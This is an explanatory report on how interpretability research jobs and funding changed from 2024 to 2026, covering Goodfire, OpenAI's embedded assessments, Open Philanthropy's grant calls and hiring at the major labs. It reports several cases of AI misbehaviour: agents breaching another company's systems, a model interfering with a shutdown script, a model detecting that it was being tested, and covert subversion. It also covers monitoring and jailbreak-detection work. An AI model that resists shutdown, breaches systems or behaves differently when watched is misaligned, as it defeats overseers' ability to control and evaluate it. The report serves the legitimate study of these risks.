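The second purpose is scientific discovery. Some networks predict biological data better than human experts can, so they may have picked up patterns that scientists don't know about. The Arc Institute, a non-profit, had trained the model Evo 2 on DNA from across the living world. Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on one of Evo 2's layers and found features that matched known biology, such as the boundaries between the parts of a gene that a cell keeps and the parts it cuts out. These matches suggest that the method works, and researchers hope that other features will correspond to something new. Goodfire then worked with the company Prima Mente to examine a model of the chemical marks on DNA, and reported a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease.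 Goodfire calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering such a model. However, it had good reason to present the result favourably in a funding announcement, and a biomarker must also work in patients to be useful.

There is little evidence of revenue. Goodfire names Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute as partners, but it doesn't state how much any of them pays, and a research partner may contribute only data and expertise. Neither of its two large funding announcements includes a sales figure. In May 2026 Goodfire announced that it had passed SOC 2 Type II, an audit of data security that business customers often require. This suggests that it was seeking such customers, but doesn't show how many it had. Its funding isn't evidence of current revenue either, because investors were buying a claim on what the company might earn later.

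The investors' money was already enough to create jobs for interpretability researchers. Goodfire recruited from the older groups. McGrath came from DeepMind, Sharkey from Apollo, and Nick Cammarata had worked with Olah on the circuits articles at OpenAI. Other employees had left start-ups and non-profits they had founded, or put academic careers on hold. Goodfire also set up a fellowship that gave some less established researchers a temporary place at the company. A fellowship can provide a first project and a mentor, as MATS does, but at an organisation that could hire the fellow afterwards. Caleb Parikh had thought this was what MATS scholars lacked.

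Goodfire had a few competitors, mostly much smaller. Tilde, founded in 2024, raised $8 million from Khosla Ventures and works on understanding and improving models in several fields. Reticular studies models of proteins. Wisent, which lets developers edit a model's behaviour through its internal activity, had raised between £250,000 and £500,000 by August 2025, roughly enough to employ a handful of people for a year or two. These companies gave researchers more choice of employer, but moving to one from Goodfire would probably have meant much less job security.

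### OpenAI's interest in buying Goodfire

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* links such breaches to OpenAI's interest in interpretability. OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke to Goodfire several times while staff were trying to understand why the company's AI had caused security breaches inside and outside OpenAI.

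According to unnamed people familiar with the talks, one senior OpenAI manager proposed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times its February valuation, or reaching some other commercial arrangement. The companies didn't agree on a sale. IT之家 reports that Goodfire's managers thought the company might be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers. One manager's proposal is not a signed offer, but OpenAI apparently took interpretability seriously enough to discuss spending billions on it.

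According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Cammarata had once worked at OpenAI, when interpretability was a much smaller concern there.

An acquisition would have made Goodfire's shareholders a lot of money, but it could have left researchers with fewer places to work. Researchers already depended heavily on three frontier laboratories, and Goodfire was one of the few employers that could hire a specialist who was on bad terms with all three. OpenAI's record with the Superalignment team also gave researchers reason to worry about what would happen if OpenAI's priorities changed again.

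### The embedded assessments

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced that staff from Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company for limited periods and examine its models and safety measures. OpenAI had to meet Altman's September promise that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access" and, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports, its agreement to independent assessments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

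Transluce, the newest of the three research organisations working alongside Goodfire, is a non-profit that Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann founded in 2024. One of its first projects, an automated system for describing what neurons respond to, was close to interpretability. It has since hired people for a wider range of work, including software for analysing the behaviour of AI agents and investigations of incidents. Someone could use interpretability skills there but might spend much of the time reading what agents did instead of studying their weights.

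The four organisations had rather different tasks:

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI | Interpretability? |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Mostly no: training records, behavioural tests and monitoring |
| Goodfire | Watch models during training, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and help correct it | Yes: analysis of models' internals |
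| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Mostly no: samples of behaviour and monitoring records |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Mostly no: review of tests, transcripts and written reasoning |

Apollo's assignment was the most detailed. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, from Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes the four claims that Apollo will examine: that training didn't give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, that demanding tests don't elicit such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it while in use by OpenAI's staff, and that people could detect the reasoning behind it. Each claim covers a possible gap in the others. For instance, a model could pass every test because it recognised the tests, but records of its ordinary use might still reveal the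 behaviour. Six people from Apollo will spend four months on this, and the organisation plans to publish two reports.

METR will study a single training run. It can choose its own priorities within that run, and OpenAI will let it sample the model at different stages. The two organisations have provisionally agreed on a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring systems, but not on its scope. Transluce has six weeks from early December to examine evaluations for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (when a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted). It hopes to return in early 2027 for about eight weeks.

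Goodfire's job was different because it writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. It calls the work "model forensics". Its staff will study internal signals during training to find known risks and strange behaviour that ordinary monitoring may miss, and OpenAI will use what they learn to improve its models. Goodfire expects to publish some findings as the project goes on. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair but needn't be a criticism, since a laboratory may well benefit from hiring specialists to find faults in its models. But it does make Goodfire's assignment the closest of the four to an ordinary commercial interpretability job, and the one that the word "assessment" describes least well.

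### Complaints about limited access

Researchers quickly complained that OpenAI had offered much less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). None could read Slack, the messaging service where OpenAI's staff discuss their work. Von Arx thought talking to employees mattered because they can point out problems that outsiders would otherwise miss.

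Under Apollo's terms, its assessors may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. They can publish what an employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, although they may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding makes the company look bad.

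Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's restrictions. OpenAI has to approve the staff Transluce sends, and it decides whether to grant requests for further access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the ones outsiders know least about. Transluce also says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

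Some of the strongest criticism came from people who had recently worked at OpenAI. The company had fired three safety employees, including Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly abandoning. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, recalled outside evaluators still negotiating over small improvements in access after Altman had made the promise.

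Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that OpenAI controls too much of the process, and calls the description of Goodfire's "deep access" the vaguest of the four. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, and Korbak and Balesni had lost their jobs there, so none of them is disinterested. But Transluce had just agreed to work with OpenAI, and its description of the terms supports their central complaint.

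OpenAI replied that there are no established standards for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and have a way to get official statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the company was sharing some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. That may be true, and the assessors may find serious problems with what they have, but they still can't open Slack as employees can.

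thezvi welcomed the programme and the choice of assessors, but noticed another omission: none of the four will mainly check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies. That would require evidence about decisions and deadlines as well as models. Interpretability can't supply it, since nothing in a model's weights records whether a manager ignored a warning.

The assessments still provide little employment. Apollo's part amounts to two person-years of work, spread over six people. They matter more as a sign that a laboratory may pay outside specialists to study its unreleased models, or at least give them access. Olah was an OpenAI employee when he studied CLIP, but by late 2026 a Goodfire employee could do similar work at OpenAI, on terms OpenAI accepted.

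### Grant-funded and venture-funded posts compared

Venture capital can pay for a larger team for longer than a grant can. At an illustrative cost of $500,000 per employee per year, including computing, Goodfire's $150 million round would support 100 people for three years. Even at twice that cost, the money would go much further than Leap Labs' grant. A grant-funded organisation may have to persuade the same few donors every year or two, while Goodfire eventually has to persuade customers or new investors. If those customers or investors lose interest, Goodfire might cut the research first.

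Neither venture funding nor philanthropy guarantees that an employer will keep working on the same subject. Conjecture had investors and changed its agenda, while Apollo had philanthropic funders and continued its evaluations after Sharkey left. Sharkey worked for both and then for Goodfire within about three years, without having to give up interpretability. A specialist could hardly have done this in 2020. But he was well known by his last move, and a beginner who lost a first job might have found it much harder to get a second.

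Start-ups generally pay better than grants. The Long-Term Future Fund often aimed to pay less than industry, while a start-up that recruits from OpenAI and DeepMind has to make an offer that their employees will consider, and it can make up for a lower salary with shares. An early employee who owned 0.1 per cent of Goodfire would have had a stake worth $1.25 million on paper at the February valuation and about $5 million at the price OpenAI reportedly discussed, before taxes and any preference given to investors. No sale took place, so she might not have been able to turn any of it into cash. A researcher on an individual grant has no chance of such a gain, but none of her grant income depends on the value of one company's shares.

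Philanthropic funders usually let researchers publish, and often want them to, because the funders benefit when other people use the results. Goodfire also publishes a good deal, which helps it attract staff and customers. Publishing is harder when another company owns the model. Goodfire's work at OpenAI is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Goodfire will publish only part of what it learns. Donations can free researchers from having to please a customer, but they still need a company's permission to describe its secret model. Transluce is accepting only computing, equipment and workspace from OpenAI and has kept editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can still ask it to remove confidential information.

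A grant also gives a researcher more freedom to choose a problem whose solution nobody wants to buy. Alexander Turner and Jesse Hoogland's team both got money for research whose value was still in doubt. An investor in Goodfire might accept that uncertainty for a few years, but would want some of the research to lead to a product. Goodfire does pay for basic research, such as Sharkey's work on parameter decomposition. In February 2026 it said that it would continue to do so, while investing more in ways to train customers' models.

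## 2025 to 2026: more money, and a narrower research promise

In February 2025 Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for technical AI safety research, nearly three times what it had awarded after its 2021 call. Interpretability featured prominently in the new call. But Google DeepMind's interpretability team was finding that its main tool did worse than a much simpler one, and by the end of the year the team had given up the goal of understanding models almost in full. The laboratories kept hiring but increasingly wanted people who could put interpretability to practical use.

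### Open Philanthropy's 2025 call

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* covered 21 research areas. Open Philanthropy expected to spend the $40 million over five months and had substantially more available if the applications were good enough. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, much less than was required in 2021, and staff expected to answer within two weeks. Open Philanthropy also encouraged people who had barely thought about these topics to apply.

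Seven of the 21 areas came under "model transparency", more than under any other heading:

- Applications of white-box techniques: using a model's internals for realistic tasks, such as steering its behaviour or finding inputs that make it misbehave.
- Activation monitoring: testing how well probes catch a model taking subtly harmful actions.
- Finding feature representations: looking for the features a model uses, preferably with something other than sparse autoencoders.
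- Toy models: building small networks that reproduce a difficulty found in large ones.
- Interpretability benchmarks: setting standard tasks on which researchers can compare their methods.
- Externalising reasoning: training smaller models that do more of their reasoning in written language.
- More transparent architectures: designing new kinds of language model that are easier to understand.

Open Philanthropy put a star beside the eight areas it most wanted to fund. Only one of the seven transparency areas, applications of white-box techniques, had a star. Four of the other starred areas involved trying to break a model's safeguards or testing ways to strengthen them. Staff explained that interpretability had few real-world uses so far, and that researchers knew of few cases where it did better than methods that ignore a model's internals. They also said they would have a high bar for new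 architectures.

This was a change from 2021, when Olah had recommended a single new circuit as a starter project. People could still apply with a new circuit in 2025, but they would have had a better chance if they could show how it was useful.

Interpretability researchers could also apply to work on estimating rare misbehaviour, a starred area outside the transparency group. If a model does something terrible on one prompt in a billion, testers who try a million prompts will probably not see it. Open Philanthropy wanted researchers to use the structure of the model's internal activity to estimate how likely such an output is. It was still somewhat interested in basic research, because it expected many existing safety techniques to fail on systems far more capable than people.

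Open Philanthropy did not fix how the $40 million would be divided between areas. An even split would have given the seven transparency areas about $13.3 million, almost as much as the whole April 2022 round. Most of the starred areas were not about transparency, so the real share may well have been smaller. Open Philanthropy cautioned that the list was biased towards subjects its grant evaluators knew, so the stars partly reflected its staff's expertise.

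### Amodei's public case for investment

In April 2025 Amodei published the essay in which he hoped for a brain scan for AI models. In it he also argued for spending more on interpretability. He thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist as early as 2026 or 2027, and considered it basically unacceptable for people to have no idea how such systems worked. He bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced models within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. On those dates, the models would arrive first unless more people and money sped up the research.

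He said Anthropic was "doubling down" on interpretability and wanted it to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. That target was at least three years earlier than his own bet, though he may have been betting on a more demanding standard. Anthropic had found about 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts, so the company had found perhaps 3 per cent of them.

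Amodei based some of his confidence on an exercise in which one group of researchers secretly gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole, and several other groups tried to find it. More than one group succeeded, and some made good use of interpretability tools. But semantic search, which finds text by its meaning and doesn't require looking inside a model, also worked well.

Amodei urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability. If they didn't want Anthropic to gain a commercial advantage from it, he wrote, they should invest too. He also invited scientists from other fields to switch, especially neuroscientists, who would find it much easier to collect data from an artificial network than from a brain. He wanted governments to restrict exports of advanced chips to China, which he thought would give interpretability more time, and to make companies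 disclose their safety practices. He didn't ask governments for research grants, though some public money had already reached the subject through the NSF's $9 million platform at Northeastern.

The essay gave no budget or number of jobs. It was encouraging for newcomers that the head of a frontier laboratory wanted many more people in the field, but he couldn't promise that anyone would hire them.

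### Google DeepMind tests its main tool

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. For the first half of the year, they mainly tried to make them reproduce a model's internal activity more accurately while keeping the features interpretable. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a December 2025 talk at a FAR.AI event, Nanda (2025) said he didn't think he had learned much in those months. Better scores didn't show whether the technique was useful, so the team began to test it on practical tasks.

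One task was to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. People keep inventing jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get round a model's safety training, so Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted a detector that would still work on prompts unlike those it had learned from. They tested their detectors on jailbreaks that were not in the training examples.

The simple method was a linear probe. When a model reads a prompt, its activity at a given layer is a list of numbers, x₁ to xₙ. The probe learns a weight for each number from labelled examples and then calculates

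w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

where b is a constant. If the total is above zero, the probe flags the prompt as harmful. A dense probe like this one uses every number in the list. The alternative was a sparse probe, which first has the autoencoder rewrite the activity as features and then uses only a few of them.

There was good reason to expect the sparse probe to win. A dense probe has many weights, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples, such as a phrase common in the old jailbreaks. A probe that relies on a few meaningful features is less likely to do this and should work better on new jailbreaks. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, a set of notes on the work, reports that the team later became less confident in this reasoning.

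The linear probes did better than the sparse autoencoders and needed little compute, and the dense probes were nearly perfect. Known faults in the autoencoders may have contributed to the gap, including features that seemed to represent a concept but stayed inactive on many examples of it. Because of this and parallel work, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority for the time being.

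The simple method scored nearly perfectly, leaving the autoencoders almost no room to beat it, so this task alone couldn't show how they would compare on a harder one. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried several other uses in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. Sparse autoencoders at first looked promising for detecting misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but simple methods without them gave similar results. The researchers added that sparse autoencoders might still be useful for other tasks. A companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, describes the findings as "substantially more negative" than the group's earlier ones, and warns that how accurately an autoencoder reproduces a model's activity may be a poor guide to its usefulness.

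The two studies are not independent, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both. But they had spent a year on sparse autoencoders and had little to gain from a disappointing result. Nanda still thinks sparse autoencoders are good for exploring a model, but he thinks simpler methods are better for detecting or changing a concept the researcher has already chosen.

The result made sparse autoencoders a less secure specialty for job seekers. A major employer had moved away from the method that some newcomers had spent 2023 and 2024 learning, and Open Philanthropy was asking grant applicants to look beyond it. But these newcomers could still use their general knowledge of model internals elsewhere, and Goodfire, by then well funded, was selling access to features found with sparse autoencoders.

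### From complete understanding to useful tasks

In July 2025 Rob Wiblin interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours. According to Wiblin, Nanda believed the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability was "probably dead". Nanda no longer saw a way to understand models deeply and reliably before competition pushed companies to deploy systems as capable as people. He had once thought interpretability had a low chance of being an incredibly big deal, but now he thought it had a high chance of being a medium-sized one. He wanted developers to combine it with other safeguards, so that one could catch what another missed.

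Nanda described a case in which his team hadn't needed to look inside the model. A model working through some maths problems had interfered with a script that would shut it down, even after being told to allow the shutdown. He worried that this might be a real sign of danger. His colleague Rajamanoharan read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering, and found that it seemed confused, because it had been told to do ten problems and couldn't do them if it was switched off. The team tested this explanation by adding to the prompt that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the task, and the resistance fell to zero.

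Nanda found this slightly embarrassing for his field's more elaborate techniques. He also pointed out that anybody could have done the study with a publicly available model. This is good news for a beginner with no grant, but it also means years of specialist training would have given her little advantage on that problem.

On 30 November 2025 Nanda published two posts about the change, and he and seven colleagues signed the main one. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, they explain that the team has moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that it thinks have to be solved if advanced AI is to go well. They called on other researchers, in companies and universities, to do the same. A project would run roughly like this:

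1. Choose something that will matter for future systems, such as making a model believe that it isn't being tested.
2. Find a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that gives some idea of whether the research is getting closer to that goal.
3. Try the simplest methods first. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists prompting, steering, probing and reading the chain of thought.
4. Design a more complicated method only if the simple ones fail.

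Researchers could still follow their curiosity for a limited time. Nanda aims for two weeks, after which researchers should look for a task that could show whether they have found something true and useful.

Nanda's favourite example came from Anthropic. When the company tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, it found none, apparently because the model had detected that it was being tested. Researchers there compared the model's internal activity on a prompt about being tested with its activity on a prompt about talking to a real user. They then subtracted the difference while the model was running. The model no longer seemed to detect that it was being evaluated, and the tests became informative again. Nanda thought this work was important, and that the field's attempts to understand models almost completely had contributed nothing to it.

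The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* estimates that pragmatic interpretability had the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers that year. The category must be loose, because the review lists Amodei and the philosopher David Chalmers among its examples of people in it.

### Replies from defenders of the ambitious aim

Some researchers thought Nanda's team was giving up the part of interpretability that could matter most. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* argues that a nearly complete understanding of a model could change the whole problem of alignment. Developers might be able to guarantee that an AI system is honestly reporting its beliefs, and to find the part of the model that searches for ways to reach a goal and give it a different goal. Pragmatic work might only make existing safety plans somewhat more effective.

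This is a strong reply if such guarantees are achievable. Nanda doesn't dispute that they would be valuable, but he told 80,000 Hours that people shouldn't expect them from any field of safety research. The disagreement is mostly about how likely they are to be achieved and how much time is left before human-level AI. Someone who expects it in three years has less reason to start a fifteen-year project than someone who expects it in thirty.

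Another objection to the proxy tasks is that important discoveries often have uses nobody could have predicted. Newton and Darwin probably could not have explained in advance how their work would change the world. A researcher who has to show a practical benefit after two weeks may never make that kind of discovery. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* likewise criticises judging interpretability by a chosen measure of performance, but admits that it is hard to persuade people to support pure research when they think little time remains.

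Slow research has sometimes paid off. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a defence of the field from Stanford, points out that Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used a new way of explaining a network's decisions to find a record-setting image classifier in 2013. Later, the discovery of induction heads, small circuits that help language models continue repeated patterns, led to better designs for another type of model. These examples show that basic interpretability can have useful results, but not that it can make advanced AI safe, because in both cases researchers used it to improve models' capabilities.

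### Google DeepMind's applied team

Google DeepMind began hiring for practical work before Nanda's team published its general argument. In early 2025 Arthur Conmy and Nanda advertised for research scientists and engineers to join a new applied interpretability subteam, in a post now part of the series *GDM Mech Interp Progress Updates*. At first the subteam would consist only of Conmy, who would run it day to day, and whoever he hired.

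The subteam aimed to make Google's Gemini models safer in use. New staff would spend about half their time on original research and half applying known methods. They might build probes to detect when someone was using a model to prepare a cyberattack. A probe uses numbers that the model already produces and doesn't alter its answers, so it can be a better choice than a more accurate detector that alters them. Conmy had already helped put such safeguards into production models, which meant solving awkward problems in software that Google had heavily optimised for speed.

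The ideal candidate had experience in machine learning engineering and had done some interpretability research on language models. Conmy and Nanda warned that a new employee would have much less freedom than a doctoral student, would sometimes do tedious engineering, and might be unable to publish details about Gemini. If a method based on the model's internals couldn't beat something as simple as changing its instructions, the subteam would work on another problem. The job would have suited someone like Conmy, who had learned interpretability on a grant and then become interested in using it, but not someone who mainly wanted to understand how a network does something like addition.

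By June 2026 the team had dropped "Mech" from the name of its series, which became *GDM Interp Progress Updates*. The change is a small sign, but it fits the team's decision to do a good deal of research that isn't mechanistic.

### Anthropic's advertisements in 2026

Anthropic kept the ambitious aim, at least in its advertisements for scientists. In January 2026 it was still recruiting people to "reverse-engineer how trained models work", and it used the same description in July. Much of the wording dated from 2023, however, so it is weak evidence of what the team did every day.

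In its January advertisement for a *Research Engineer, Interpretability*, Anthropic wanted engineers to run research experiments and build tools for them, and preferred people who had contributed to AI research projects. By April it had rewritten the advertisement to say that engineers would help bring interpretability into safety audits of its most capable models, "with real deadlines". It no longer required any research experience. Anthropic explained that engineering had become a bottleneck as the research matured, and now described the work as similar to training and running any large language model.

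In August Anthropic advertised another kind of job, *Software Engineer, Infrastructure, Interpretability*. The engineer would be one of the first members of a new infrastructure group and would give researchers secure access to the company's most capable models, manage petabytes of research data, and help turn research code into dependable audit software. Anthropic described the interpretability team as studying what happens inside models and applying its best techniques to keep them safe, whereas four months earlier it had mentioned only reverse-engineering.

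Anthropic offered scientists $315,000 to $560,000 a year in January and $350,000 to $850,000 by March, while the range for research engineers stayed at $315,000 to $560,000. The increase suggests that Anthropic did not want to shrink the specialty, though competition for AI researchers of all kinds may explain much of it.

The team also seems to have grown. In Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Manager, Interpretability*, from January 2026, the company said it had no openings for managers but was "actively growing" its numbers of engineers and scientists. It hasn't published a headcount to compare with the 18 people it had in June 2024. In April 2024 Anthropic had advertised the scientist's job in four cities, including London, and welcomed remote workers, but in 2026 it listed only San Francisco and considered remote work case by case.

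### OpenAI's current posts

When OpenAI resumed hiring for interpretability in 2025, it advertised for someone to develop a research plan in mechanistic interpretability. OpenAI described the team as "collaborative and curiosity-driven" and said the team also tried to build models whose internals were easier to understand. The job was closer to Olah's 2021 programme than to Google DeepMind's applied jobs.

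By 4 December 2026 the title had changed to "Researcher, Alignment Interpretability", and OpenAI listed the position under its Alignment group. It also listed a separate position for research on whether people can use a model's chain of thought to monitor it, the same simple method that had settled the shutdown case at Google DeepMind. OpenAI evidently still wanted interpretability researchers two and a half years after it dissolved the Superalignment team, and it now grouped them with other alignment researchers. The job title doesn't show how many people OpenAI meant to hire or whether it still had a separate interpretability team.

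### What candidates now had to show

All three laboratories advertised interpretability jobs after the disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, and Anthropic created new kinds of post. There is no sign that the revision of the field's aims caused a fall in hiring. It is harder to say how much hiring rose, because a company can use one advertisement to fill several posts or none. The change in the work itself is much clearer:

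| Job | Date | Main work | Experience wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied interpretability scientist or engineer, Google DeepMind | Early 2025 | Safeguards for models in use | Machine learning engineering and some hands-on interpretability |
| Interpretability researcher, OpenAI | 2025 | A research plan in mechanistic interpretability | Strong engineering, quantitative and research skills |
| Research scientist, Anthropic | March 2026 | Reverse-engineering models | A research record in any field and some interpretability |
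| Research engineer, Anthropic | April 2026 | Research software and safety audits | At least five years of building software |
| Infrastructure engineer, Anthropic | August 2026 | Secure access to models, data and audit software | Significant experience of secure, large-scale systems |

Redwood had accepted people with no experience of interpretability in 2022, but for a training programme, which isn't comparable to a job at a frontier laboratory. Anthropic asked much the same of its scientists in 2026 as it had in 2023, but it had become harder for a candidate to stand out. After several years of courses, mentored programmes and public lists of problems, many more applicants could show "some work on interpretability". On its application form, Anthropic asked scientists to link to their publications or other research, and directed people who had none to the engineering job.

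A candidate for applied work also had to show that her method beat a simple alternative. In 2022, someone building a detector for deceptive answers might have impressed an employer by finding a feature that seemed to represent deception. By 2025, Google DeepMind would have wanted to know whether an ordinary probe, or just asking the model, worked equally well. She would also have needed to be comfortable with production systems, which are hard to practise on outside a large company.

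Engineers faced a different requirement. In April 2024 Anthropic advertised for a *Research Engineer, Interpretability* with "significant software engineering experience". By 2026 it was asking for "5-10+ years". Experienced engineers could now apply without having read any interpretability papers, but recent graduates could not easily meet the stated standard, even if they knew the research well.

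### The Anthropic Fellows programme

The Anthropic Fellows Program provides funding and mentorship to promising technical people "regardless of previous experience". Anthropic asked people to apply by 26 April for the group starting on 20 July 2026, and accepted applications for later groups at any time.

In April 2026 Anthropic's *Join our team* listed fellowships in AI safety, AI security, reinforcement learning, and machine learning systems and performance, as well as a general listing. Fellows could work in London, San Francisco or Ontario, or remotely within the United States. A beginner in London could work with Anthropic's researchers through a fellowship, although the company advertised its permanent interpretability jobs only in San Francisco.

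Like Goodfire's fellowship, the programme gives newcomers a mentor at a company that could later hire them. A fellow can also produce the publication requested on the application form for the scientist job. But none of the listed streams was only for interpretability, so someone who joined the AI safety stream hoping to reverse-engineer models might find that the available mentor studied something else.

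## How openings in interpretability compared with those in other agendas

By September 2025, interpretability seems to have had slightly more paid research posts than evaluations, and many more than control or agent foundations. Its lead over evaluations depends mostly on how one classifies Anthropic's staff. Scalable oversight is hard to rank because companies don't publish the size of the lab teams that do much of the work.

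### How many people worked on each agenda

The most useful figures come from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). Its author listed 67 active organisations that do technical AI safety research, put each in a single category and estimated its full-time staff. The estimates add up to 604 people, about twice the author's figure for 2022. 80,000 Hours had also put the field at around 300 people in an earlier career review. The totals for the agendas compared here are:

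| Agenda | Organisations | Full-time staff | Main employers in the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 10 | 122 | Anthropic (40), Goodfire (29), Transluce (15), David Bau's group (12) |
| Evaluations | 3 | 100 | UK AI Security Institute (50), METR (31), Apollo (19) |
| Control | 2 | 11 | Redwood Research (10), Luthien (1) |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | Dovetail (5), CORAL (2), Orthogonal (1) |
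| Scalable oversight | No separate category | Unknown | Google DeepMind, Anthropic, UK AI Security Institute |

The author looked at each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn and published research, then made an intuitive guess. One reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30. Another noticed that, since 2022, the author had raised the estimates for earlier years, and suggested that the new total might also be far too low. The author attributed part of the change to a new method, which applies an organisation's present size to every year of its existence. That makes the data a poor guide to growth, since it shows DeepMind with 30 safety researchers in 2010.

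Placing each organisation in a single category affects the ranking more. All 40 people at Anthropic count as interpretability researchers, although the company also has teams for oversight, control and evaluations. Without those 40, interpretability has 82 people and falls behind evaluations. Moving only Transluce to evaluations would also put interpretability behind, by 107 people to 115. But the interpretability count leaves out Neel Nanda's team, because Google DeepMind is in a miscellaneous category. Everyone at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, is also counted as an evaluator, although the institute works on control and oversight too.

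*Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* counts people by topic instead of by employer, and its figures are much higher. Its 14 interpretability topics add up to between 384 and 934 full-time researchers, and the upper figure is larger than the other count's total for the whole field. The reviewers used only public information and spent about two hours on each topic. Some people appear under several topics (Nanda is under at least three), so the sum probably counts them more than once.

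The review's 12 evaluation topics add up to at least 361 people, about as many as work on interpretability in this broad sense. But the interpretability total includes people who steer models, build lie detectors or trace a behaviour back to the training data. Reverse-engineering and sparse autoencoders, the work most people mean by mechanistic interpretability, account for only 150 to 300 people, so someone who wanted to do that work was probably entering a smaller field than evaluations. Neither agenda is the largest if one counts everybody who trains models to behave as their developers want. The reviewers estimate that group at more than 500 people "in some sense", mostly on the laboratories' ordinary product teams.

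### Where the grant money went

Open Philanthropy's grants in 2024 favoured evaluations much more clearly. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (2024) sorts the technical grants in Open Philanthropy's database by subject. Of the $28 million granted that year by October, about $19 million (68 per cent) went to evaluations and benchmarks. Most of those grants came from a call for better tests of language models. Interpretability shared the remaining $9 million with robustness, forecasting, training programmes and several other subjects.

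Grants for everything except evaluations had fallen quickly:

| Year | Technical grants excluding evaluations |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $62.1 million |
| 2023 | $43.4 million |
| 2024 (projected) | $10.8 million |

The author spent a few hours on the analysis and classified most grants by their names, so a general grant to an organisation with an interpretability team may be under another heading. The figures also cover only one funder and leave out the laboratories and Goodfire's investors, which by then paid for many interpretability jobs. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) tried to show funders how much money each agenda had already received, but found this hard to establish.

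Open Philanthropy may still have been interested in the other agendas. Peter Favaloro, who makes technical safety grants there, wrote that it had too few grantmakers and had struggled to hire more. He also wrote that when it looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to fund. Open Philanthropy's $40 million call followed in early 2025. A newcomer who needed a grant therefore had quite different prospects in 2022, 2024 and 2025, even with the same research plan.

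### What employers said they wanted

MATS has twice interviewed employers about the people they needed. For *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), its staff held 31 anonymous interviews in the winter and spring of 2024, lasting between half an hour and two hours. They spoke to senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders, social scientists, strategists and policy experts. They then divided researchers into three types:

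- Connectors develop new research directions by linking theory to experiments. Paul Christiano and Alex Turner are examples.
- Iterators run many experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next one. MATS puts Nanda and Chris Olah in this group.
- Amplifiers know enough about the research to help with it, but are most valuable as managers and communicators.

The laboratories' safety teams mostly wanted experienced Iterators, who could work through a long list of planned experiments. Organisations with fewer than ten staff also wanted Iterators. Once an organisation had around 20 people, it tended to need Amplifiers to manage its staff. Few employers wanted another Connector, because the founder of a small organisation usually had more ideas than the staff could test. One interviewee complained of "a lot of 'idea guys' around who don't actually have very good ideas". A MATS author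 recalled several requests for something like 50 more Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors.

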